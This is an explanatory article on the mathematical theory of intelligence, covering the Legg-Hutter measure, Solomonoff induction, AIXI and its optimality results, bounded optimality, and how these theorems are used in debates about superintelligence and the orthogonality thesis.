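# The mathematical theory of intelligence, its limits, and its use in arguments about AI risk

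## What is a mathematical theory of intelligence, and how does it differ from a machine-learning course?

A mathematical theory of intelligence is a body of definitions and theorems about agents in general, including people, animals, programs, and machines that nobody has built. Researchers define what it means for an agent to do well, then try to prove how well any agent could do and which problems no agent can solve. The best-developed version is universal AI, which the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded in 2000. It draws on probability, decision theory and the theory of computation, and owes little to the engineering of neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI products.

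Its theorems matter outside mathematics because people on opposing sides of the debate about advanced AI use them in their arguments. Some cite them to argue that we should expect superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that it would be hard to control. Others cite theorems about limits to argue that this fear is overblown. A third group doubts that results about ideal agents have much bearing on trained networks.

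### The basic concepts

In the standard model, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and usually a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money won is the reward. Everything else, including any bias in the coins, belongs to the environment.

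A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of actions and observations. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and it is the best one if the coins are fair, because one head comes up half the time, while zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that suspects the coins are biased needs a policy that depends on how often heads has come up, because two heads is the most likely result if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. Legg and Hutter allow the policy to be produced by a computer program, a function that no program could compute, or a person pushing buttons.

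A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the agent's task is to make the total large. One of Legg and Hutter's examples gives 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 0.3 for hot, so the agent does best by staying warm. Which of two agents does better can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round for ever. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The usual remedy is to discount the future, multiplying a reward *i* rounds ahead by γ^i for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95 the agent in effect looks about 20 rounds ahead, but whatever γ is chosen, some task requires looking further. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more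 than 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected sum of all the rewards it receives there.

Something is computable if a program can work it out in finite time, as it can the thousandth prime number. An endless record of coin tosses is almost certainly not computable, because no finite program would print it, but the probability of each result, one half, is computable. Legg and Hutter allow environments that involve chance, but only if their probabilities are computable. Without that restriction, some environments would have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them on a computer, and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

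Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very low K because a short loop can print it. A million coin tosses almost always have a K close to a million, since no program much shorter than a full copy will reproduce them. This gives a precise meaning to "simple", an idea that intelligence tests implicitly rely on. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. Since both rules fit the data, choosing 10 depends on a preference for the simpler rule.

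Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise beliefs. It assigns each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies that by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A gambler who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees three heads in a row, should assign probability 8/9 to the coin being two-headed.

The core of universal AI combines these ideas. The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a starting probability, which is higher for hypotheses with shorter programs. Solomonoff induction, named after the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, makes predictions by Bayesian updating from that prior. AIXI, the central agent of universal AI, uses the prior to plan as well as predict.

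### One task, two kinds of question

Theorists of intelligence and students of machine learning both work on predicting the next symbol of a sequence, so this problem shows how their approaches differ. A student starts by choosing an architecture, such as a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier symbols forward from step to step. *Dive into Deep Learning*, by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, progresses from linear regression to such networks. In its chapter on recurrent networks, the target is the input text shifted by one token (a character, a word or part of a word). The student then adjusts the network to minimise its loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the token that came next, and tests the result on text held back from training.

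For a classifier, the test score would be accuracy. For language, their chapter on language models uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Lower is better, but The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* says the lower limit confuses practitioners, because zero is out of reach and they cannot tell how good a model is without knowing the optimal value.

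Theorists start by asking for the smallest number of errors that any predictor could make. Suppose that a sequence consists of 0s and 1s and that some unknown program prints it. One predictor gives every program that prints an endless sequence a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. (If no program is the opening stretch of another, the weights sum to at most 1.) At each step, it discards the programs that have already disagreed with the data and predicts whichever symbol has more of the remaining weight behind it. Each time it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong symbol and is discarded, so after *m* mistakes at most 2^−*m* is left. The shortest correct program, which is *K* bits long, is never discarded. Its weight of 2^−*K* is therefore always part of what is left, so *m* cannot exceed *K*. If the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000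 bits long, this predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

That argument uses no architecture, training set or loss function. Solomonoff induction extends the idea to sequences that involve chance. According to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), Solomonoff induction has the lowest cumulative prediction error of any method when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

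No program can correctly predict more than half of a series of fair coin tosses in the long run. For any predictor that is itself a program, there is also a computable sequence on which it is wrong every time, produced by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each forecast. If the thousand-mistake predictor above were a program, the sequence built this way would have a finite K and yet cause endless mistakes, which contradicts the bound. The ideal predictor is therefore not a program, and nobody can run it.

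The textbooks differ in the same way. *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn and PyTorch* (Géron, 2025) covers overfitting, tuning settings, a full project from data exploration to evaluation, clustering and anomaly detection, transformers and diffusion models, fine-tuning pretrained models, and agents trained by reward. The publisher advertised an earlier version, *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn, Keras, and TensorFlow* (Géron, 2022), with the words "concrete examples, minimal theory". *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) starts with Bayesian sequence prediction, then covers agents in general, AIXI, the senses in which AIXI is optimal, and settings with several agents, before turning to approximations that a computer can run. Its last two chapters cover safety and the philosophy of AI, and no chapter title includes neural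 networks.

Both books include practical work. Hutter and colleagues write for late undergraduates and supply algorithms to implement and experimental results to compare against, and Géron's readers also train agents by reward. The books differ in approach. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes most AI research as bottom-up, since people extend existing algorithms and see how far they reach. Universal AI is top-down, in that its researchers first define the best possible agent and then look for approximations that are practical to compute.

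### Where the border blurs

Much work falls between a mathematical theory of intelligence and a machine-learning course. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for decades a standard university textbook, is organized around rational agents, so many students who never hear of AIXI still learn the agent-environment model in their first weeks. Hutter objects that the agent view alone is a framework rather than a theory, because it leaves open how the agent should learn about an unknown environment.

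Russell objects to the ideal itself. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), an edited talk, he calls perfect rationality a nonstarter as a goal for AI, since nobody can compute the best move even on a chessboard, which is tiny compared with the real world and fully visible. He proposes aiming instead for bounded optimality, which means finding the best program for a given machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a related proposal from the 1950s, when the economist Herbert Simon called for a concept of rationality suited to the computing power that organisms actually have.

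*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the formal version. It fixes a machine and a set of environments, considers every program the machine can run, and picks the one with the highest expected score. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. That number is finite, so at least one of the programs must be the best at tournament chess under time limits. A program that always calculates the perfect move may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

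Russell and Subramanian also solve some small cases. In one, a mail-sorting machine must read an address before the next letter arrives. It has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second method. If the letter may come at any moment within 10 seconds, running all three from fastest to slowest gives an expected quality of 0.25, while the most accurate method alone gives 0.21. Theorists and engineers could both recognise this as their kind of problem. But the proofs cover only simple machines with a fixed menu of methods, and tasks that start afresh after every decision. Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists for a realistic machine, but gives no general way to find it. They wrote that their proposal to define AI as the study of bounded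 optimality might or might not last.

Learning theory is the other large overlap, and many machine-learning courses teach some of it. Its best-known branch, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, began with Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 and gives guarantees about how many examples are enough for a learner. If a learner chooses among 1,000 candidate rules, 100 random examples are enough for 95% confidence that any rule fitting all of them will err on at most a tenth of new cases from the same source. This guarantee holds for any algorithm that picks a fitting rule, including ones that a computer can run, whereas the bound of K mistakes applies to one ideal predictor that nobody can run. Unlike universal AI, PAC learning assumes that the future resembles the sample and that the learner's actions do not change what comes next.

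### A short history

The first result was Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1950 he asked how one might judge whether a machine thinks. Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI got its name, published the universal prior in 1964. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The same year, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and many later arguments about risk come from his.

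For decades these ideas stayed at the edge of the field. Hutter blames the dominance of logic in early AI, under figures such as Marvin Minsky, though he admits that his account is a caricature. In 2000 he combined Solomonoff's prediction with the theory of sequential decisions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He acknowledged in the abstract that the result has a major drawback, which is that no program can compute it. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Shane Legg developed the measure of intelligence that he and Hutter had proposed. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. By 2011 a scaled-down approximation of AIXI had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

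The link to safety research became explicit in 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its agenda on agent foundations. MIRI's researchers held that the existing theory lacked basic pieces, including an account of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, brought universal AI into a leading laboratory's discussion of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place universal AI at the upper end of a scale, above human-level AI and superintelligence. They concede that the theory is separated from current practice by a significant gap and is not the main driver of modern AI.

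### From theorem to real system

Most of the debate about risk concerns that gap. Arguments that draw on this mathematics have three parts: a theorem about a model, a premise that real AI systems are enough like the model for the theorem to apply to them, and a claim about those systems. The premise is the linking assumption, and authors often leave it unstated.

Genewein and colleagues start from the theorem that Solomonoff induction is the most data-efficient predictor on average. They link this to current systems by assuming that training a very large network to predict internet text approximates Solomonoff induction with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. They claim that current methods might therefore reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. They call the argument neither complete nor conclusive, which seems right, since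 a network could improve at predicting text for a long time without approaching the ideal on other tasks.

Sceptics' arguments take the same form. Computer scientists have strong evidence that the hardest instances of some planning and search problems need more computing time than any machine could supply. To conclude that superintelligence is infeasible, one has to assume that the problems that matter in practice resemble those instances, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well in a small fraction of the worst-case computing time. People who think the theory has little bearing on neural networks can accept every proof and reject the assumption that links the proofs to those networks, so more mathematics about ideal agents will not answer them. Researchers have to study a particular trained network to find out whether it behaves like a reward maximiser, or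 like a Bayesian reasoner with a prior that favours short programs.

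## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula?

In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed a formula that gives every possible agent a single score for general intelligence. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. Most describe an individual who deals with an outside world, has a goal, and meets situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Reasoning, planning and memory count only so far as they help the agent succeed, so the definition applies to a dog or a program as well as to a person. To express it mathematically, they had to decide which environments to include, how much weight to give each one, and how to define success.

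### The formula

The result is the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

In the formula, π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. Each expected reward is multiplied by its environment's weight, and Σ denotes the sum of these products over all environments in E.

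The environment determines what earns a reward, so the formula has no symbol for the goal. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments, and E contains both.

Some environments have to count for more than others, since E is infinite and equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard betting on simple patterns as part of intelligence, even when the bet goes wrong. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and a player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes every time, but on that round the questioner, without warning, shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. A test consisting only of this game would reward luck over intelligence,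 but an average that favours simple environments rewards players who trust simple patterns.

The total reward in each environment must be bounded for the sum to work. If one environment could give unlimited reward, every agent that found it would have an infinite score, regardless of its performance elsewhere. With the cap, V is never above 1, and since the weights add up to no more than 1, every score lies between 0 and 1. An environment can stay within the cap if its rewards shrink over time, for example to at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third.

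### A worked example

Suppose only three environments existed: a light switch, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine, their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. On another, the light switch takes 3 bits and the maze takes 2.

| | Light switch | Maze | Card game | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | | |
| Weight on machine 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 | | |
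| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.169 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.253 | 0.291 |

On machine 1, agent A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.256, and agent B's is 0.253. B does better in two of the three environments, but A leads because the light switch has twice the weight of the maze and eight times that of the card game. On machine 2, B leads by 0.291 to 0.169. The agents behave the same way in both cases, but the order changes because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the reference machine fixes that language.

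By a standard theorem, switching reference machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. That hardly matters for a string whose shortest program has a million bits, but it can matter a great deal for the score. A shift of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the example one bit was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that a change of machine could reorder agents, but expected little effect on highly intelligent ones if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that some reference machines give AIXI close to the lowest possible score.

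Experiments can partly settle whether natural choices of machine cause trouble. The score is not computable, because K is not, but one can estimate it by drawing random programs and testing agents in the environments those programs describe. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports such a test on one simple machine. Agents that the experimenters expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small modifications to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one machine and small variations on it.

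### What the score favours

The score ranks simple learners much as one would expect. An agent that responds to each observation with the action that has brought the most reward so far scores higher than one that acts at random. An agent scores higher still if it also remembers its last two moves, or if it gives up a small reward now for a larger one on the next step.

The formula can rank specialised programs in an unexpected order. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, with a program that can only learn to continue a row of 0s or a row of 1s. The trivial program scores higher because its environments are much simpler than chess. Legg accepts that this is counter-intuitive, but notes that it happens only with artificial examples, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of 0s.

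The problem goes beyond chess computers. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Two agents could therefore differ enormously in their ability at complex tasks and still have nearly the same score. Complexity is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is easy.

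### Rival definitions

The Legg-Hutter score does not depend on how an agent gets its results. Legg says explicitly that a clever algorithm and an absurdly large table of precomputed answers deserve the same score if they perform equally well. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different standard. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs particular tasks. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test this. If one system reaches a given level at chess after fifty games and another needs fifty million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's standard, although they now play equally well. The Legg-Hutter score also penalises slow learning, because an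 agent loses reward while it learns, but it gives full credit to an agent whose designers built in the answers.

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment while having too little knowledge and too few resources (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, doesn't meet this condition because it has unlimited computing power, although it starts without knowledge of its environment. Wang's view is close to that of Simon and Russell, who also thought a theory of intelligence should start from limited machines.

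These definitions differ most in how they rate agents that nobody can build. No computer could store a table of answers for every situation, so a real machine that does well across many unfamiliar tasks probably has to learn efficiently from limited experience. Such a machine would rate highly under all three definitions.

### The objection to a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept most of the informal definition. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they reject adding up the results, because they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the great many possible goals and environments. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model would give a very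 different number. Human performance isn't a neutral standard either, since people fail at nearly everything in the deep sea and would seem unintelligent to a dolphin that judged them by echolocation.

They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. On this view, a system that makes a bizarre mistake may still have general intelligence, and a high IQ score does not show that it has broad abilities.

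Oldenburg and colleagues find the same assumption in the formula, which weights and adds performance in different environments and so treats it as comparable. They call those who accept this realists and those who deny it pluralists. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that there is no best navigator, only navigators suited to different places. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem in different ways. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from any other.

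The worked example weakens one possible defense of the score, that simplicity provides the principled weighting Chilson and Schwitzgebel cannot find. Someone still has to choose the machine that defines simplicity, and that choice can decide which agent scores higher. But their objection does not affect the ranking when one agent earns at least as much reward as another in every environment and more in some, because that agent scores higher under any positive weights. A machine that outperformed people at virtually every task would be superior to them whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

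The objection is a more serious problem for claims about growth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless levels of intelligence can be ordered. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion can avoid this problem by forecasting something measurable, such as the speed of AI research, but must then argue separately that the gain carries over to other abilities.

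People's view of intelligence also affects which dangers they look for. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists see superintelligence as the main risk and seek a unified solution, while pluralists expect different threats in different domains. Both could be right, since a system could be dangerous in one field without surpassing people overall.

### A scale that does not end with humans

Hutter argues that intelligence comes in degrees, so it is better measured on a scale than by a pass-or-fail test. AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter scale by construction, and the formula does not refer to people. Nobody knows how humans would score. Legg suggests that the human score may not be especially high, even compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the kinds of information that human senses supply.

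People who think superintelligence is likely use this formula to argue that the human level is not special, so progress need not stop there. The formula supports the first claim, but it does not show that anyone could build a machine that scores far above a person. The highest-scoring agent is not computable, and physical limits and cost determine how close a real machine could come to it.

*From AGI to ASI* applies the scale to forecasts. Genewein and colleagues place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) much higher. They suggest that an ASI should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

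They add that their use of the score "is not literal". They use it as a continuum so that they do not have to fix exact thresholds. A real system may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, even if the ideal measure rises smoothly with computing power. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's design and training method, or a trained network should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system might still beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks. They also grant that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

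Genewein and colleagues need these caveats because they define AGI and ASI by tasks that people care about, while the score depends mostly on very simple environments. They assume a significant gap in score between AGI and ASI. If the objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* is right, that gap could be tiny, since a human-level system might already do well in most of the heavily weighted environments. The score could be limited to tasks that people care about, but Genewein and colleagues note that a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees proved for AIXI. The continuum is therefore better read as an analogy than as a measurement.

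### Could an intelligent system have any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, a machine intelligent enough to work out what is good would not necessarily want it. The thesis is about what is possible and gives no probability that a machine will have harmful goals.

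The Legg-Hutter formula seems at first to prove that a highly intelligent agent must be good at achieving opposite goals. Genewein and colleagues describe the score as covering all computable environments with all computable reward functions. One environment might be a heated room that gives a reward of 1 when it is warm and 0 when it is cold, and another might be a room that works identically but rewards cold. Their programs are almost the same length, so the score gives them similar weight, and the best agents must be good at both warming and cooling. The same holds for a pair of worlds where one rewards healing and the other rewards harm.

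But the formula assumes this separation. Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment and measured the ability to obtain it, so an agent cannot gain or lose intelligence by having better or worse aims. Someone who believes that intelligence includes recognising which aims are worth having will reject the definition, and nothing derived from it can refute them. Legg concedes that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly. He included it in the environment partly for convenience, because that was sufficient for his purposes.

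Another mismatch is that the score measures how well an agent pursues goals set from outside, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns a system's own goals. An agent that tried to cool every room, whatever the reward, would lose points in a room where warmth is rewarded. To get from the formula to the thesis, one has to take a capable reward-seeking agent, attach a device that rewards it for some chosen outcome, and count the two together as a system with that goal. This seems reasonable. It gives a consistent model in which great ability serves an arbitrary goal, provided that a program can check whether the goal has been met. Anyone who thinks great ability can't be combined with an arbitrary goal of this kind then has to explain what the model leaves out.

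Even if the thesis is true, we cannot predict from it which goals a trained network will have. Training usually shapes a network's abilities and goals together, and it might produce only a narrow range of the goals that are possible in principle. The goals in that range could be harmless or harmful.

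## What would the best possible agent do, and what has been proved about it?

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so the best possible agent would choose its actions the way AIXI does. The theorems about AIXI's predictor, Solomonoff induction, are strong, but those about the whole agent, which also plans, are much weaker, as Hutter helped to prove in 2015.

### Predicting an unknown source

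The universal prior assigns a string x the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when its program is an endless series of fair coin tosses. The tosses begin with any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so x has a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)). Solomonoff induction predicts the symbol after x by comparing the probabilities of the strings that extend x by one symbol.

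The limit of K mistakes applies to sequences that a program prints without any element of chance. With a loaded coin or a noisy signal, even someone who knows the source exactly will often guess wrong, so a fair test compares probabilities instead of counting mistakes. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's result for sequences of 0s and 1s:

Σ E[(ξ − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), summed over all rounds

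In each round, μ is the true probability that the next symbol is 0, and ξ is Solomonoff induction's estimate of that probability. E is the expected value, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The bound holds up to an additive constant that does not depend on the source. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. An error of 0.1 in one round adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 35,000 rounds on average.

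The proof is short when chance plays no part. If the predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, its squared error is (1 − p)², which is at most −½ ln p. Summing this bound over all rounds gives −½ times the natural logarithm of the product of the p's. That product is the prior probability of the whole sequence, which is at least 2^(−K), so the total squared error is at most ½ × K × ln 2.

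A similar bound covers decisions based on the predictions. Suppose that K(μ) is again 1,000 bits and that a forecaster who knows the source makes 100,000 errors. Solomonoff induction makes at most about 18,000 more. When that forecaster has made 10 million errors, the excess is at most about 168,000, or 1.7%. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computing time is ignored. The only assumption about the source is that some program can compute its probabilities.

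### The AIXI equation

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so prediction alone is not enough. If the agent knew its environment, it could find the best policy by working backwards from the last round, averaging over chance events and choosing the best action at each point. Hutter keeps this calculation and puts the universal prior in place of the known environment:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

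Here k is the current round and m is the last round that the agent takes into account. In each round, a is the action and e is what the environment returns, which includes the reward r. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. The innermost sum, Σ(q), covers every program q that would have returned exactly what the agent has seen so far, given its past actions, and would go on to return eₖ to eₘ in reply to actions aₖ to aₘ. A program of ℓ bits counts 2^(−ℓ). Programs that disagree with the past drop out, and this is how AIXI learns.
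2. The agent multiplies this weight by the total reward in that possible future.
3. Σ(eₘ) adds up the results for everything the environment might return in the last round, and max(aₘ) selects the last action with the highest total. The agent repeats this for the round before, and so on back to the present.
4. At the outermost step, arg max gives the action with the highest total, and the agent takes it.

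AIXI repeats the whole calculation every round. Because the choices alternate with the sums, the agent can plan to base later actions on what it will have learned by then. The calculation therefore includes the value of information, and as Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore.

Hutter imagined an agent with something like a video camera for input and a life of about 2^32 rounds. Each round would have roughly 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and input, so the agent could never learn by trying them all. The equation also places the agent outside its environment, with no model of itself as a physical object.

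### When is it worth exploring?

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that lever B always gives a reward of 1, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that B always gives nothing. One pull of B would show which hypothesis is true, and the agent could then switch back to A.

With n rounds left, pulling A every time earns 0.5n. Trying B once and then using the better lever earns an expected 0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1), which is 0.6n − 0.4. This is more than 0.5n only if more than 4 rounds remain.

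Now suppose 0.2 of the probability moves from "B pays nothing" to a new hypothesis, that trying B ends all reward for good. Trying B then earns an expected 0.2n + 0.6 × 0.5(n − 1), which is 0.5n − 0.3. This is less than 0.5n for every n, so the agent never tries B.

| Rounds left | Always pull A | Try B, no trap | Try B, possible trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
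| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 49.7 |

The agent's choice depends on the probability it assigns to the trap. If that probability were only 0.1, the agent would try B whenever more than 7 rounds remained.

The more fearful agent cannot learn from experience whether its fear is justified, because it always pulls lever A. A gives a reward of 0.5 under all three hypotheses, so pulling it never changes their probabilities. If B in fact gives 1, the agent gets only half the available reward forever, although each of its choices is the best one given its beliefs.

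### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing". AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a fraction ε of the maximum future reward, and a suitable machine exists however small ε is. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic.

A prior can make an agent follow a given policy by putting most of its weight on one punishing environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves as an ordinary universal prior would predict. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives zero reward forever. Suppose the ordinary prior keeps a fraction ε = 0.01 as much weight as the punishing environment. Both make the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes changes their relative weights. Deviating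 can therefore earn at most 1/101 of the maximum reward in expectation, and following the policy is better whenever its expected reward is more than 1/100 of the maximum.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a version in which every environment has a heavily weighted twin that punishes departures from the policy. In both versions, AIXI departs from the policy only when following it offers so little reward that AIXI has little to lose. Similarly, in the lever example, if A gave a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.5, even the agent that fears the trap would try B when more than 6 rounds remained.

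The dogma can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half on average. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because later punishment cannot deter it.

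Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to rule them out. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter, but a dogmatic machine with a simple policy can meet this requirement. For ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on the complexity of the policy, and "do nothing" is very simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. An earlier attempt to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because its equations had no solution.

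The theorem shows that no guarantee for AIXI can cover every machine, but it does not show that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary programming language. Solomonoff induction is less sensitive to the choice of machine, since changing the machine adds only a constant to its error bound.

### What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, if the environments include all the computable ones.

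The proof uses "buddy environments". If policy Q seems to beat policy P everywhere, there is a first situation in which the two choose different actions and Q goes on to do better. A buddy environment leads up to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes P's choice and 0 forever to any other. It is computable even if P is not, because a short list of past events and one action are enough to define it. Q does worse than P in this environment, so Q does not beat P everywhere. The argument works for any P, so even an agent that always takes the same action is Pareto optimal.

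*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal predictor is also Pareto optimal, but the predictor has the error bound as well. No bound of that kind can exist for agents, because an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake, while a predictor that guesses wrong is shown the right answer and can continue. For example, in one environment, pressing left in the first round brings a reward of 1 forever and pressing right brings 0 forever. In another, the buttons are swapped. Both environments have very short programs, but no agent can do well in both.

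AIXI is still Bayes-optimal, which means that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over environments under AIXI's own prior. This follows directly from the definition, and a Bayes-optimal AIXI can do badly in the environment it is actually in.

Asymptotic optimality instead requires that, in every environment of some class, the agent's expected future reward eventually comes close to the best that any policy could get from that point on. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would meet this standard in all computable environments, but this turned out to be false. In the lever example, an agent that never tries B because it might be a trap is Bayes-optimal but not asymptotically optimal. If B in fact gives a reward of 1, the agent gets 0.5 less per round than the best policy forever.

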